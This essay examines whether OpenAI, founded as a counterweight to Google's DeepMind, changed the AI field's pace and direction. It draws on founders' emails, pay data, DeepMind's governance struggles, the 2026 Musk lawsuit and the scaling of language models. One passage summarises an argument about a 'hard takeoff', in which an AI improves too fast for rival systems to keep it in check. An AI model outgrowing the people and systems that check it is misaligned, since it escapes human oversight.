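# Does a safety-focused lab founded as a counterweight change the AI field? The case of OpenAI and DeepMind

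## What would it mean for one lab to change a whole field?

DeepMind and OpenAI are artificial intelligence (AI) companies that set out, five years apart, to build machines with general rather than specialised abilities. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in November 2010. The company made its name with programs that learned to play Atari video games and, later, the board game Go. Its Go program, AlphaGo, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014; press reports of the price ranged from $400 million to $650 million. In April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, another of its AI research groups, to form Google DeepMind.

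OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research company. Its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015), named Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs, listed donors who had committed $1 billion, and promised to encourage its researchers to publish. OpenAI expected AI to reach human performance, in the extreme case, on "virtually every intellectual task", and wanted a leading institution to exist by then that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. The founders also did not want Google and DeepMind to be the only ones building such systems. A "counterweight lab" here means a lab founded so that a feared rival will not be alone at the front of the field.

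Both companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Legg coined it again in 2001, without knowing of Gubrud's paper and nine years before he co-founded DeepMind. There is still no agreed way to tell how close a system is to AGI. Burnell and colleagues, who wrote their paper at Google DeepMind, propose testing systems on ten mental faculties and comparing the results with those of a sample of adults with at least a secondary education. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines the standard as the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. Nobody can yet say by how many months OpenAI moved the date of AGI, because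 there is no such date and no settled test for it. It is more practical to ask whether OpenAI changed the timing of events that do have dates, such as the first release of a certain kind of model.

### Pace and direction

A lab can change a field's pace or its direction. Pace is how early a given AI capability arrives and how fast capabilities improve. Direction is which methods, products, safety practices and rules the field adopts. A lab can change one without the other. For example, if it persuades competitors to publish safety rules but their models still come out on the same dates, it has changed only the field's direction. Releasing a chatbot a year before a competitor would have built the same one changes only the pace, at least at first.

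Release dates are an imperfect measure of pace because a company can finish a model and keep it in-house. Training compute, the amount of computation that goes into making a model, tracks effort more directly. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research organisation that monitors the industry, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a lab that runs a year behind the trend trains its best model with about a fifth of the computation that the leaders use.

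Money is another measure, but the result depends on the data series. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), adds up mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes, private investment and public offerings in AI companies worldwide. The total rose from $25.4 billion in 2015 to $360.7 billion in 2021 and $581.7 billion in 2025. But in 2023, the first full year after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, it fell by about a fifth, to $201 billion. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing at roughly six times a year in 2023. Both can be right, because the Stanford total covers deals in companies and leaves out what the large technology firms spend on their own data centres. Credible data could therefore be used to argue either that ChatGPT drew money into AI or that it did not.

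Pay is a rough guide to how hard labs compete for people. Metz (2018), in *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*, found from OpenAI's 2016 tax filing that it had paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million that year, and Ian Goodfellow, who joined in March, more than $800,000. Wilkins, in *Your Jaw Will Hit the Floor*, cites a Wall Street Journal finding that stock awards at OpenAI averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 employees. The 2016 and 2025 figures are hard to compare, because the first are for two star researchers at a non-profit that could not offer stock and the second is an average across a whole company. They also don't show which employers drove up pay. Sutskever told Metz that he had turned down offers worth several times what OpenAI paid him, so the large companies were already willing to pay more than OpenAI.

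A field's direction is harder to measure in numbers. Opinion polls show whether the public worries about AI, and speeches and newspaper archives show which worries people are willing to voice. For safety practice, the natural measure is the number of frontier safety policies, the published rules in which a lab states which safeguards it will have before it builds or releases models with dangerous capabilities. Comparing the dates and wording of these policies can show which labs borrowed from others. However, a published rule is weaker evidence of safety practice than a rule the lab follows, and outsiders often cannot check whether labs follow their rules. The overview of Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) notes that almost all leading developers report results on tests of capability, while their reporting on tests of responsible AI remains spotty.

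### How a new lab reaches the rest of the field

A newcomer can affect labs it does not control in at least eight ways, and for each there is a standard reason to doubt that the newcomer made the difference.

| Route | How it works | Why the change might have come anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | The lab draws researchers away from rivals, raises pay and brings together people who would not have worked together | The same researchers would have done similar work elsewhere |
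| Published results | Papers and code show that a method works, and others copy it | Other labs were already trying the method |
| Products | A release shows customers what is possible and gives rivals a standard to meet | A rival had a similar product nearly ready |
| Investors' attention | A visible success persuades investors to fund AI, including the lab's competitors | Investors were already putting in more each year |
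| Rivals' reactions | Competitors reorganise, cut testing short or release early for fear of losing ground | The competitors were already racing one another |
| Public argument | The lab's leaders talk about risk, and journalists and politicians take the subject up | Powerful systems would have alarmed people whoever built them |
| Imitation of its rules | Others copy its safety policy, publication policy or legal structure | Governments or customers were about to demand the same |
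| Splinter labs | Staff leave and found labs of their own | The same people would have left some other employer to do it |

Several of these routes were open to OpenAI almost immediately. It employed 52 people in 2016 and had recruited some of them from Google and Facebook. Metz quotes Chris Nicholson, who ran an AI start-up, on why a famous name is worth the money: "You are hiring everyone they attract." Researchers also left. In 2017 Goodfellow went back to Google after 11 months, Andrej Karpathy went to lead AI at the car maker Tesla, and the roboticist Pieter Abbeel and two colleagues set up a company, Embodied Intelligence. Former staff later founded much larger companies. Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati founded with other former OpenAI researchers, raised $2 billion in its first funding round in July 2025.

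The routes can have opposing effects. A lab may argue publicly for caution and, in the same month, release a product that makes its competitors hurry. The release adds to race dynamics, the pressure on each lab to go faster or take more risk because its rivals might. Even strong evidence about one route is therefore not enough to judge OpenAI's effect on the field.

### What followed from the lab, and what depended on it

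Suppose a reader finds a clear chain of events in the table, in which OpenAI released a product, newspapers covered it, and legislators held hearings. The hearings followed from OpenAI, but they *depended* on OpenAI only if they would not have happened without it. Finding out requires comparing the actual history with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the lab had not been founded and everything else had been the same.

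In an online discussion of OpenAI's record, defenders credited the company with waking people up to AI by releasing its models. One participant asked them to imagine that OpenAI had held GPT-4 back. Other labs, with less to chase, might have moved more slowly, but one of them would eventually have released something that frightened the public at about the same stage of the technology. So OpenAI's release caused a scare that would have happened anyway, give or take some months, whereas the extra hurry among the labs might never have happened without it.

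This framework is useful, but it isn't enough to support the conclusion. Another participant replied that how the systems were released may matter as well as the stage at which they were released. Several impressive systems came out within a few months of each other, and that alarmed people, while a series of small improvements might have alarmed nobody. If so, the alarm also depended partly on OpenAI. The claim about the race is open to challenge too, because Google, Microsoft and Meta had reasons to compete with each other even without OpenAI.

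Any estimate of how much one lab changed the field depends on which labs are imagined away. If OpenAI had never existed but DeepMind had, Google would probably be the leader. Without DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic (a lab that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021), the leaders would likely be Google Brain, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia, and different people would be in charge. Critics who wish that no lab had ever pursued AGI are therefore asking about a different history from critics who object to OpenAI in particular.

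Counterfactual effects also do not add up to the total effect. If two founders start a company that neither could have started alone, each made the whole difference, so their effects sum to twice the company. ChatGPT depended on the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and on OpenAI's decision to build ever larger models with it. If both were necessary, both get full credit. The reverse happens when two labs are equally ready to make the same release. Removing either one would change almost nothing, so neither seems to matter, though removing both would change a lot.

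### A worked example

For pace, the natural unit is the advance: the number of months by which an event came earlier than it would have in the counterfactual. Nobody observes the counterfactual date, so an estimate has to spread probability over several possible ones. The following figures are invented, purely to illustrate the method. A lab achieves some result. Without the lab, the first rival to match it would have done so 18 months later with probability 0.7, or 36 months later with probability 0.3. The expected advance is

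0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 36 = 12.6 + 10.8 = 23.4 months.

The advance of 23.4 months is an average of the two histories, weighted by their probabilities. The slow history contributes almost half of the total, although it is much less likely than the fast one. Moving 0.1 of probability from the fast history to the slow one adds 1.8 months. Two people who agree on every fact about the rivals' projects can therefore reach very different estimates if one of them gives more weight to the chance that nobody else would have bothered for years.

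The figure also applies to only one event. Whether later events move by the same amount depends on what limits progress. If the limit is computing power, and chips get cheaper on their own schedule, an early result may not make later ones come much sooner, and the wait for the next one is longer. If the limit is ideas, finding one early can lead to everything that builds on it happening earlier too.

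Numbers like 18 and 36 can't be reliably estimated by looking up when a rival matched the result and treating the gap as the advance. Two biases distort that estimate in opposite directions.

First, the lab may have sped up its rival. Once a result is public, competitors know that it is possible, roughly how to achieve it and what they lose by being late. If so, the rival got there sooner than it would have on its own, and the observed gap understates how much earlier the result came because of the lab.

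Second, the lab may have hired people who would otherwise have worked for the rival. Sutskever and Goodfellow both came to OpenAI from Google. If Google had kept them, it might have reached the same result sooner, in which case the observed gap overstates the lab's effect. It is hard to say by how much, because that depends on whether they would have worked on the same problem at Google and whether their managers would have given them the computers.

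In symbols, if G is the observed gap, s the months that the rival saved because of the lab's example, and h the months that it lost because the lab had taken its people, then

advance = G + s − h.

If the observed gap is 12 months, again an invented figure, the advance is 15 months when s = 8 and h = 5, and 9 months when s = 5 and h = 8. Unless there is independent reason to think one bias outweighs the other, the observed gap is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the advance.

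### Evidence without a control group

In a drug trial, researchers estimate what would have happened without the drug by comparing patients who received it with patients who did not. The AI field has no such comparison group, because every lab that might serve as one read OpenAI's papers, competed with it for staff or sold products against it. Even a lab on another continent can read the same papers. That leaves four kinds of indirect evidence.

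The most vivid evidence is documents that show motive, such as emails, internal memos and court exhibits. A message from the time in which a manager orders a project to go faster because of OpenAI is good evidence that the manager was thinking about OpenAI, and better evidence than an interview given years later. But people may write such messages to motivate staff or defend a budget, and each side in a lawsuit picks the documents that suit it. Even a sincere message doesn't show what would have happened without OpenAI, since the manager might have found another reason to hurry the following quarter.

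Timing is often more decisive because it can rule out possible causes. If a rival began a project before the lab published anything, the lab's publications did not prompt the project, though they may have led the rival to finish it sooner.

A break in a trend can suggest that a lab had an effect if the lab could plausibly have moved that trend. The Stanford investment totals grew by about a third in each of 2014, 2015 and 2016, so they show no break in the first year after OpenAI's founding. This is only weak evidence against any influence, because Metz reports that OpenAI spent about $11 million in its first year, too little to show up directly in the $33.8 billion invested in AI worldwide in 2016. Chip capacity, by contrast, surged in 2023, and Epoch AI dates the surge to the period after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. But Epoch AI also notes that Nvidia's new H100 chip led the surge,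 so a better chip and a new demand for chips arrived together. One way to separate their effects would be to find out how many of those chips buyers had ordered before ChatGPT came out.

The last kind of evidence is comparable cases, such as other labs founded on similar reasoning and earlier scientific races that a new competitor entered. There are few of them, and they differ from OpenAI in money, secrecy and the number of existing rivals. They can show that a mechanism is real, for instance that established teams hurry when a newcomer appears, but they can't be used to estimate how many months OpenAI sped up the field.

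## Why was OpenAI founded, and how did DeepMind respond?

Elon Musk tried to buy DeepMind almost two years before he helped found a competitor, OpenAI. He had met DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis in 2012, when both had money from the investor Peter Thiel. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis at length for his history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), retold their conversation in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. Musk said he had the most important scientific project in the world, because people could move to Mars if something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that an AI could build its own rocket and follow them. After a long silence, Musk said he wanted to do AI too.

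Rich buyers were already competing for DeepMind, a leading AI lab, well before OpenAI existed. DeepMind needed money. It had no product to sell, and according to *Book review*, an online review of Mallaby's book, Thiel had given up on further investment by late 2012. Google, Facebook and Musk all wanted to buy the company. Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis doubted that Mark Zuckerberg understood how much AI mattered, since Zuckerberg had been just as excited about 3D printing when they talked over dinner. Hassabis turned Musk down because Musk lacked the computers to train AI systems. Google had them, and it bought DeepMind in January 2014.

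Hassabis hoped that one careful lab would develop AGI on behalf of everyone, which Mallaby calls the singleton scenario. He pictured elite scientists working in a secluded research centre, much like the Manhattan Project. Google could pay for such a group, but the group also needed oversight, and Hassabis wanted an ethics board to provide it. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2014 that he was setting one up inside Google. 9to5Google's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* repeated his explanation that his researchers were still playing Atari games but were "on the first rungs of the ladder".

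Mallaby writes that Musk was still bitter about the rejection a year later and called Hassabis an evil genius, citing a computer game named *Evil Genius* that Hassabis had once worked on. Musk had also quarrelled with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, who thought it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity.

### Altman's proposal

Emails are the best evidence for what happened next. Some became public through Musk's 2024 lawsuit against Sam Altman and OpenAI, and OpenAI published others in its own defence. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* puts them in order. Both sides chose what to release, and redactions hide several passages.

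On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He expected to attract many of the 50 or so best researchers, and he wanted a non-profit to hold the technology for the world while the staff earned what a successful start-up pays. Musk answered two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange from the court file.

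Altman assumed that AI would arrive and asked only who should build it first. He did not discuss whether a second project would bring AI sooner, or whether Google would hurry once it had a competitor. The case for a counterweight lab depends on both questions. If a new entrant makes everyone go faster, the benefit of a better winner has to outweigh the harm of having less time to prepare. Altman's first proposal also resembled Hassabis's singleton. Both men wanted to gather most of the best people into one project, and both compared it to the Manhattan Project, but they differed over who should own it.

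Altman sent Musk a fuller plan on 24 June. The lab would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". Altman called this the distributed version of the future and thought it the safest. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". Seven to ten people would start work in a spare building in Mountain View. A foundation would own the technology, and where its proper use was not obvious, Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz would decide. Researchers would receive shares in Y Combinator's start-ups, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. Altman also proposed holding back a letter on AI regulation until the lab was under way. Musk replied that he agreed on everything.

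The lab took its final shape in November. Altman proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before anyone released a technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and he wanted researchers' contracts to refer to it. Musk wanted the lab to be independent of Y Combinator, and he suspected that an ordinary company with a non-profit beside it would work better than a non-profit alone. When Greg Brockman, another co-founder, sent him a draft announcement, Musk told him to give a much bigger funding figure than $100 million, to avoid "sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He suggested $1 billion and promised to cover whatever the other donors did not.

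OpenAI's launch announcement on 11 December included the $1 billion figure. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) puts Musk's actual contributions at $38 million over several years. The $1 billion mattered mainly as a signal to recruits that the lab would last. Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent.

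### The meeting at SpaceX

In August 2015, between Altman's June plan and OpenAI's launch, DeepMind's safety board met at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk attended, as did Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder who later appeared among OpenAI's donors. In Mallaby's account, as quoted in *Book review*, Hassabis had invited both men in good faith, and they listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they had heard to "double-cross" him.

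Musk did not get the idea of a rival lab from his meeting with DeepMind's board. Altman had proposed the lab in May, and Musk had accepted a plan for it at least five weeks before the meeting. Mallaby himself told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that Altman put the idea to Musk.

The passage may be best read as Hassabis's grievance, but part of the grievance is still justified. Musk attended a confidential discussion of DeepMind's safety after agreeing to help build its competitor, and Hassabis's anger suggests that nobody had told him. That is arguably a worse breach of trust than hearing the plans and then deciding to compete.

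It is also possible that the meeting made Musk more determined. In June the project was a handful of people in a borrowed building, and by late November he was promising to guarantee $1 billion. The archive contains no emails between 24 June and 20 November, so it doesn't show why he changed his mind about the scale. The messages from November and December deal with salaries, legal structure and publicity, and none mentions anything Musk had learned about DeepMind's research. It is less clear whether Hoffman heard of the plan before or after the meeting, because Altman did not name him in the May or June emails.

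### Safety or Google's power?

Mallaby told the podcast host Yascha Mounk, in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, that Musk and Altman's first discussions were all about safety, and about being safer than DeepMind. The emails only partly support this. Safety appears in the June plan and in the proposed bylaws, and the safety bylaw would have been a real constraint if the board had used it. But in the 2015 emails, the founders never explained how they would make a powerful system safe, or what DeepMind was doing that was dangerous. When they mentioned Google, they described it as the wrong owner of the technology or as a richer employer.

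The founders would probably have replied that the safety problem was who owned advanced AI. In March 2016 a fact checker from *Wired* asked Brockman whether OpenAI thought that putting advanced AI in as many hands as possible was the best protection against misuse. Brockman drafted an answer for Musk's approval, writing that if many agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. On this view, having two or more leading labs is safer than having one, even if none of them knows much about controlling its systems.

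On 2 January 2016, less than a month after the launch, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court papers sent Musk an essay that identifies a weakness in this theory, "Should AI Be Open?" by the blogger Scott Alexander. The essay considers a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves so quickly that others have no time to respond. It argues that if a hard takeoff is possible and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would let an unscrupulous person with enough hardware skip the difficult part and build the unsafe version. Other AIs couldn't keep it in check because it would outgrow them too fast.

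Sutskever, the research director, accepted much of this. He wrote back that it would make sense to become less open as the lab got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that publishing everything was still the right strategy in the short and perhaps the medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk agreed in a one-word reply.

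Sutskever's email is weaker evidence that OpenAI's openness was insincere than is often claimed, because Brockman's draft for *Wired* also warned that the lab might one day hold back a dangerous technology. But Brockman said the lab would publish to benefit the world, while Sutskever's reason was recruitment, which someone who took the founding announcement at face value would not have guessed.

Musk's emails show a strong fear of DeepMind. On 19 February 2016 he put the chance that DeepMind would succeed in building "a deep mind" within two or three years at probably more than 10%, and said it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. He wanted a high sense of urgency and a significant result within six to nine months. In a more measured reply, Sutskever wrote that nobody could build AI yet because the key ideas were missing, and that a field-altering result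 would take longer. On 22 February, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given what he called its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. OpenAI published the exchange in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024).

This is an example of race dynamics inside OpenAI. Overestimating competitors may be sensible for one company, but if two companies do it, both will hurry more than the facts justify. In 2016 the pressure was mostly on OpenAI. Mallaby describes DeepMind at that time as far ahead of OpenAI and "super chill" about it.

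OpenAI's founders meant the lab to offset Google, but they were willing to rely on Microsoft, another technology giant, provided that it got no say. This bears on whether they objected more to concentrated power itself or to Google having it. In September 2016 Altman sent Musk draft terms under which OpenAI would pay $10 million for $60 million worth of Microsoft's cloud computing, evaluate Microsoft's software tools and help to promote them. Musk said the terms made him feel nauseous. A few days later Microsoft dropped the promotion requirement and offered $50 million with a right for either side to leave at any time. Musk let the deal go ahead so long as Microsoft did not use it in its marketing.

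Musk's record makes it hard to believe he objected to concentrated power in general. He had tried to buy DeepMind for himself. According to OpenAI, when the founders discussed a for-profit company in 2017, he demanded majority ownership and absolute control. OpenAI is his opponent in court, but a message from the time supports its account. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", so it would be a mistake to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They risked losing their best-known backer by saying this, which makes their concern about power more credible than his. They also doubted Altman's motives. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes them asking him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

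The founders did not all want the same thing. Altman first argued that someone other than Google should be first, and within a month he also made a safety argument. Musk cared intensely about who won. There is stronger evidence that Brockman and Sutskever cared about the principle itself, but it comes from a dispute in which they also stood to lose control of their lab.

### What the trial settled

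Musk sued Altman and Brockman, accusing them of breaching a charitable trust by abandoning the founding mission he had given money to support, and of enriching themselves in the process. He also sued Microsoft, accusing it of helping them. He wanted up to $150 billion paid to OpenAI's non-profit, Altman and Brockman removed, and the for-profit company broken up.

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates for the different claims as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022. Musk filed in 2024, and the jury evidently thought he had known enough to sue years earlier.

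The verdict therefore leaves open whether OpenAI kept its founding promises. According to Goldman (2026), *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, the court would otherwise have had to decide whether the founders' messages to Musk had created a formal charitable trust, and whether Altman and Brockman had violated it when they restructured the company so that the non-profit board no longer had sole control. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had given his money without conditions and had himself supported a for-profit arm. Musk called the ruling a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States.

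Even a ruling on the merits would not have settled why OpenAI was founded, because a founder can sincerely want to make AI safe without making a legally binding promise to a donor, or make such a promise for selfish reasons. The lawsuit is useful to the history mainly for the documents it made public.

### Bidding for researchers

DeepMind first tried to keep people from joining OpenAI. On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk he had "just got word" that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI the next day, and that DeepMind staff were cornering researchers at NIPS, the field's main conference. Altman's information was secondhand, and he had a reason to alarm Musk, because in the same message he asked for permission to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000. But Mallaby independently says that DeepMind tried hard to stop Sutskever leaving Google, and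 Brockman later referred to the large sums Google had offered him. Sutskever committed to OpenAI on the day of the launch.

OpenAI first offered its founding staff $175,000 a year plus a small stake in Y Combinator's start-ups. The day after the launch, it raised every salary by $100,000, or 57%, in response to DeepMind's threat or the rumour of it. It also asked each person to promise to ignore all counteroffers. The raise is the best-documented effect of the rivalry on pay. Musk's message of congratulation went to eight people, and for a team of that size the raise would cost $800,000 a year.

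Pay elsewhere was already higher than this. In February 2016 Brockman sent Musk a list of what other companies were paying or offering.

| Employer | Person | Yearly package on Brockman's list |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | "John", presumably the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman | $250,000 in all; he thought he could get $300,000 |
| Facebook | "Wojciech", presumably the co-founder Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million, a verbal offer |
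| Facebook | Andrew Tulloch | $800,000, much of it in stock |
| Google | Ian Goodfellow | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock |
| Apple | Several people it was trying to hire | $550,000 in cash, probably with stock on top |
| OpenAI | Founding team | $275,000 and 0.25% of Y Combinator stock |
| OpenAI | New recruits | $175,000 and a $125,000 target bonus, or stock instead |

Goodfellow's and Tulloch's packages were what they already earned, and Tulloch was already receiving his stock in stages under an earlier grant. Google and Facebook had thus pushed pay far above OpenAI's level without pressure from OpenAI. A list from a single month can't show how fast pay was rising, and Zaremba's offer may have been high because Facebook knew that OpenAI wanted him. DeepMind, the rival that OpenAI's founders feared most, had made the lowest outside offer on the list.

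OpenAI tried to close the gap with stock. Brockman reckoned that a $125,000 bonus would buy 0.12% of a Y Combinator batch. Because employees could not sell the stock for eight years, he discounted its eventual value by 20% for each year of waiting. Working backwards, the eventual value was

$125,000 ÷ 0.8⁸ ≈ $745,000,

which he rounded to $750,000. He admitted that the stock was hard to value exactly. The larger number made a better recruiting pitch, but it was only worth as much as the start-ups turned out to be.

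Brockman asked Musk whether to hold firm on the pay offers to Tulloch, who worried about taking such a large pay cut, and Goodfellow, who wanted to be able to buy a house near San Francisco. Musk told him to offer more, writing that either they got the best people in the world or DeepMind would whip them. Goodfellow joined, and Metz found that OpenAI paid him at least $800,000 for 2016. That was well over twice the standard package for new recruits and slightly more than his yearly pay at Google.

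OpenAI probably raised researchers' pay, but only modestly at first. A few dozen people could do this work, and another determined bidder will raise the price of a scarce skill even if it usually pays less than the others. But the founding team accepted less than they could have earned elsewhere because they liked the mission or one another. OpenAI had to match Google's pay only when it wanted particular people from Google.

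### DeepMind's search for independence

The founding of OpenAI also affected DeepMind's oversight. Musk could no longer sit on DeepMind's oversight board, since he could hardly advise the lab on safety while co-chairing its competitor. This direct effect was awkward for a lab whose founders said that safety came first. But the board was already in trouble. The meeting at SpaceX had ended without agreement on how outsiders should oversee DeepMind, before Hassabis knew that a rival was coming. DeepMind lost a board member because of OpenAI, and may have lost some trust in outsiders, but the board was already not working.

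Google may have decided after this episode that DeepMind shouldn't confide in more outsiders. It had good reason to, because an outsider DeepMind had confided in became a competitor within four months. The emails in the Musk case come almost entirely from OpenAI's side, so they can't show whether anyone at Google reasoned this way.

From 2016 to 2019, DeepMind's founders negotiated with Google over who should control the lab. One proposal was a "3-3-3" board, with three seats each for DeepMind, Google and independent members, so that neither company could outvote the other without support from independent members. The founders also worked on a plan to leave Google. They wanted $5 billion for this, of which Hoffman pledged $1 billion. The talks failed, and DeepMind stayed in Google without an independent board.

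DeepMind's need for money helps to explain why leaving Google was so hard. Mallaby estimates that Google was putting nearly $1 billion a year into DeepMind's research. At that rate, even if costs had stopped growing, $5 billion would have funded the lab for about five years, and Hoffman's pledge would have funded it for about one year. DeepMind would also have had to buy or rent computers to replace Google's, which were the reason Hassabis had chosen Google over Musk in 2014. *Book review*, citing Mallaby, reports considerable tension around 2017 between Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who sounded short-sighted about AI's potential. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who understood it better, had stepped back from running the company. Mustafa Suleyman was the keenest of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board, but the reviewer thinks he lacked the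 political skill to get one.

DeepMind's founders wanted outside control before OpenAI existed. Hassabis had been uneasy about joining Google, and he was setting up his ethics board in 2014, more than a year before OpenAI was founded. OpenAI may have strengthened the founders' bargaining position by showing that researchers would leave Google for a lab with a public mission. But it was a poor model for funding one, since by mid-2017 its own leaders had concluded that they needed far more computing power than a non-profit could afford. Hoffman's pledge is also evidence against the idea that OpenAI had divided the field into hostile camps, since he had helped fund OpenAI and was now ready to fund DeepMind's separation from Google. The best explanation for the failure of that separation is that Google was unwilling to give up control of a lab it was paying for, and DeepMind could not pay for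 itself.

OpenAI's founding had little visible effect on DeepMind's research plans in these years. Mallaby says that the company carried on without much worry until ChatGPT. Hassabis and his colleagues looked down on OpenAI's work as engineering, "all brute force and no intelligence", but they did use some of it. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had used an OpenAI algorithm to train simulated figures to run and jump over obstacles, and had acknowledged this in its papers. The method, called proximal policy optimisation, trains a system by trial and error and limits how far its behaviour can change at each step. OpenAI had helped its rival by publishing its research as usual, while Musk, its co-chair, was deeply worried about DeepMind's progress.

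OpenAI's founding probably did the most damage to the singleton scenario, in which a single project would develop AGI. Mallaby writes that believers in this scenario saw OpenAI's creation as the biblical Fall. Their disappointment is understandable, since a group of the field's best researchers had refused to accept Google as the home of a single project. But there had never been only one project. Google ran Google Brain alongside DeepMind, and Facebook had its own well-funded lab. For the singleton to work, Facebook would have had to stand aside, and governments and other companies would have had to trust Google with AGI. Musk and Altman were the first people with money behind them to announce publicly that they didn't trust Google with it.

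## Did OpenAI bring large language models forward?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. Others invented the idea and the design that made it practical. But in 2020 OpenAI showed with GPT-3 how much such a program improves just by being made bigger, and other leading labs published similar models over the next two years. The dates of these models can be used to estimate roughly how many months OpenAI brought large language models forward.

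### Predicting the next word

The program first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, an algorithm compares those probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the program's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to make that token slightly more probable. Because the next token is already in the text, nobody has to label examples by hand, and a developer can train on as much text as it can collect and process. Researchers call this pretraining because a lab can then train the model further for a particular job.

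*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) traces language modeling to Claude Shannon, who in 1948 used tables of word pairs to generate text such as "the head and in frontal attack on an english writer". Such tables become unmanageable when they cover more than a few words of context. Neural networks replaced them, but before 2017 these were usually recurrent networks, which read a passage one token at a time. That made it hard to split the work across many chips.

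Google researchers removed this obstacle in 2017 with the transformer. For each token, a transformer calculates how much weight to give every earlier token and combines their information in those proportions. In the sentence "The nurse who trained my sisters was tired", it can learn to give "nurse" more weight than "sisters" when it predicts "was". During training, chips can do these calculations for all the tokens at once, so a developer with more chips can train a larger model on more text in the same time. Researchers use the term "scaling" for improving a model mainly by adding computation, data and parameters.

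### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

OpenAI published GPT-1, short for generative pre-trained transformer, in June 2018, with 117 million parameters. The researchers pretrained it on books, then trained it further on each task they wanted it to do. Four months later Google published BERT, a transformer with 345 million parameters that learns by filling in missing words from the text on both sides. GPT-2 followed in February 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, and it could attempt tasks such as summarising an article without being trained specifically for them. The chip maker Nvidia trained Megatron, with 8.3 billion parameters, in 2019, and Google's T5 had 11 billion that October, so OpenAI did not have the largest language model a few months before GPT-3.

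What OpenAI did have was a forecast of how much more size would help. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of many sizes and measured the loss of each. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. For models with all the text they can use, they found that the loss L depends on the number of parameters N as a power law:

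L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076

The exponent is small, so the loss falls slowly. Doubling N multiplies it by 2^−0.076 ≈ 0.949, a cut of about 5%. But each doubling cuts the loss by the same proportion, so a lab could estimate how good a much larger model would be before paying for it. The formula gives a loss of about 2.30 at GPT-2's size, 1.5 billion parameters, and about 1.60 at 175 billion, the size OpenAI chose for GPT-3. At those losses, the smaller model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 10%, and the larger model about 20%.

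Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide additional computation between model size and training text. They advised a lab with ten times the computation to make its model about 5.4 times larger and train it on about 1.9 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, credits this advice with leading to very large models such as GPT-3. In 2022 DeepMind's researchers found, with a model named Chinchilla, that the advice was partly wrong and that labs should increase the text about as fast as the model. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimates that following DeepMind's rule would cut the computing cost of a GPT-3 equivalent to about a third. OpenAI put too much of its computation into model size, but it was right that a bigger model would be much better.

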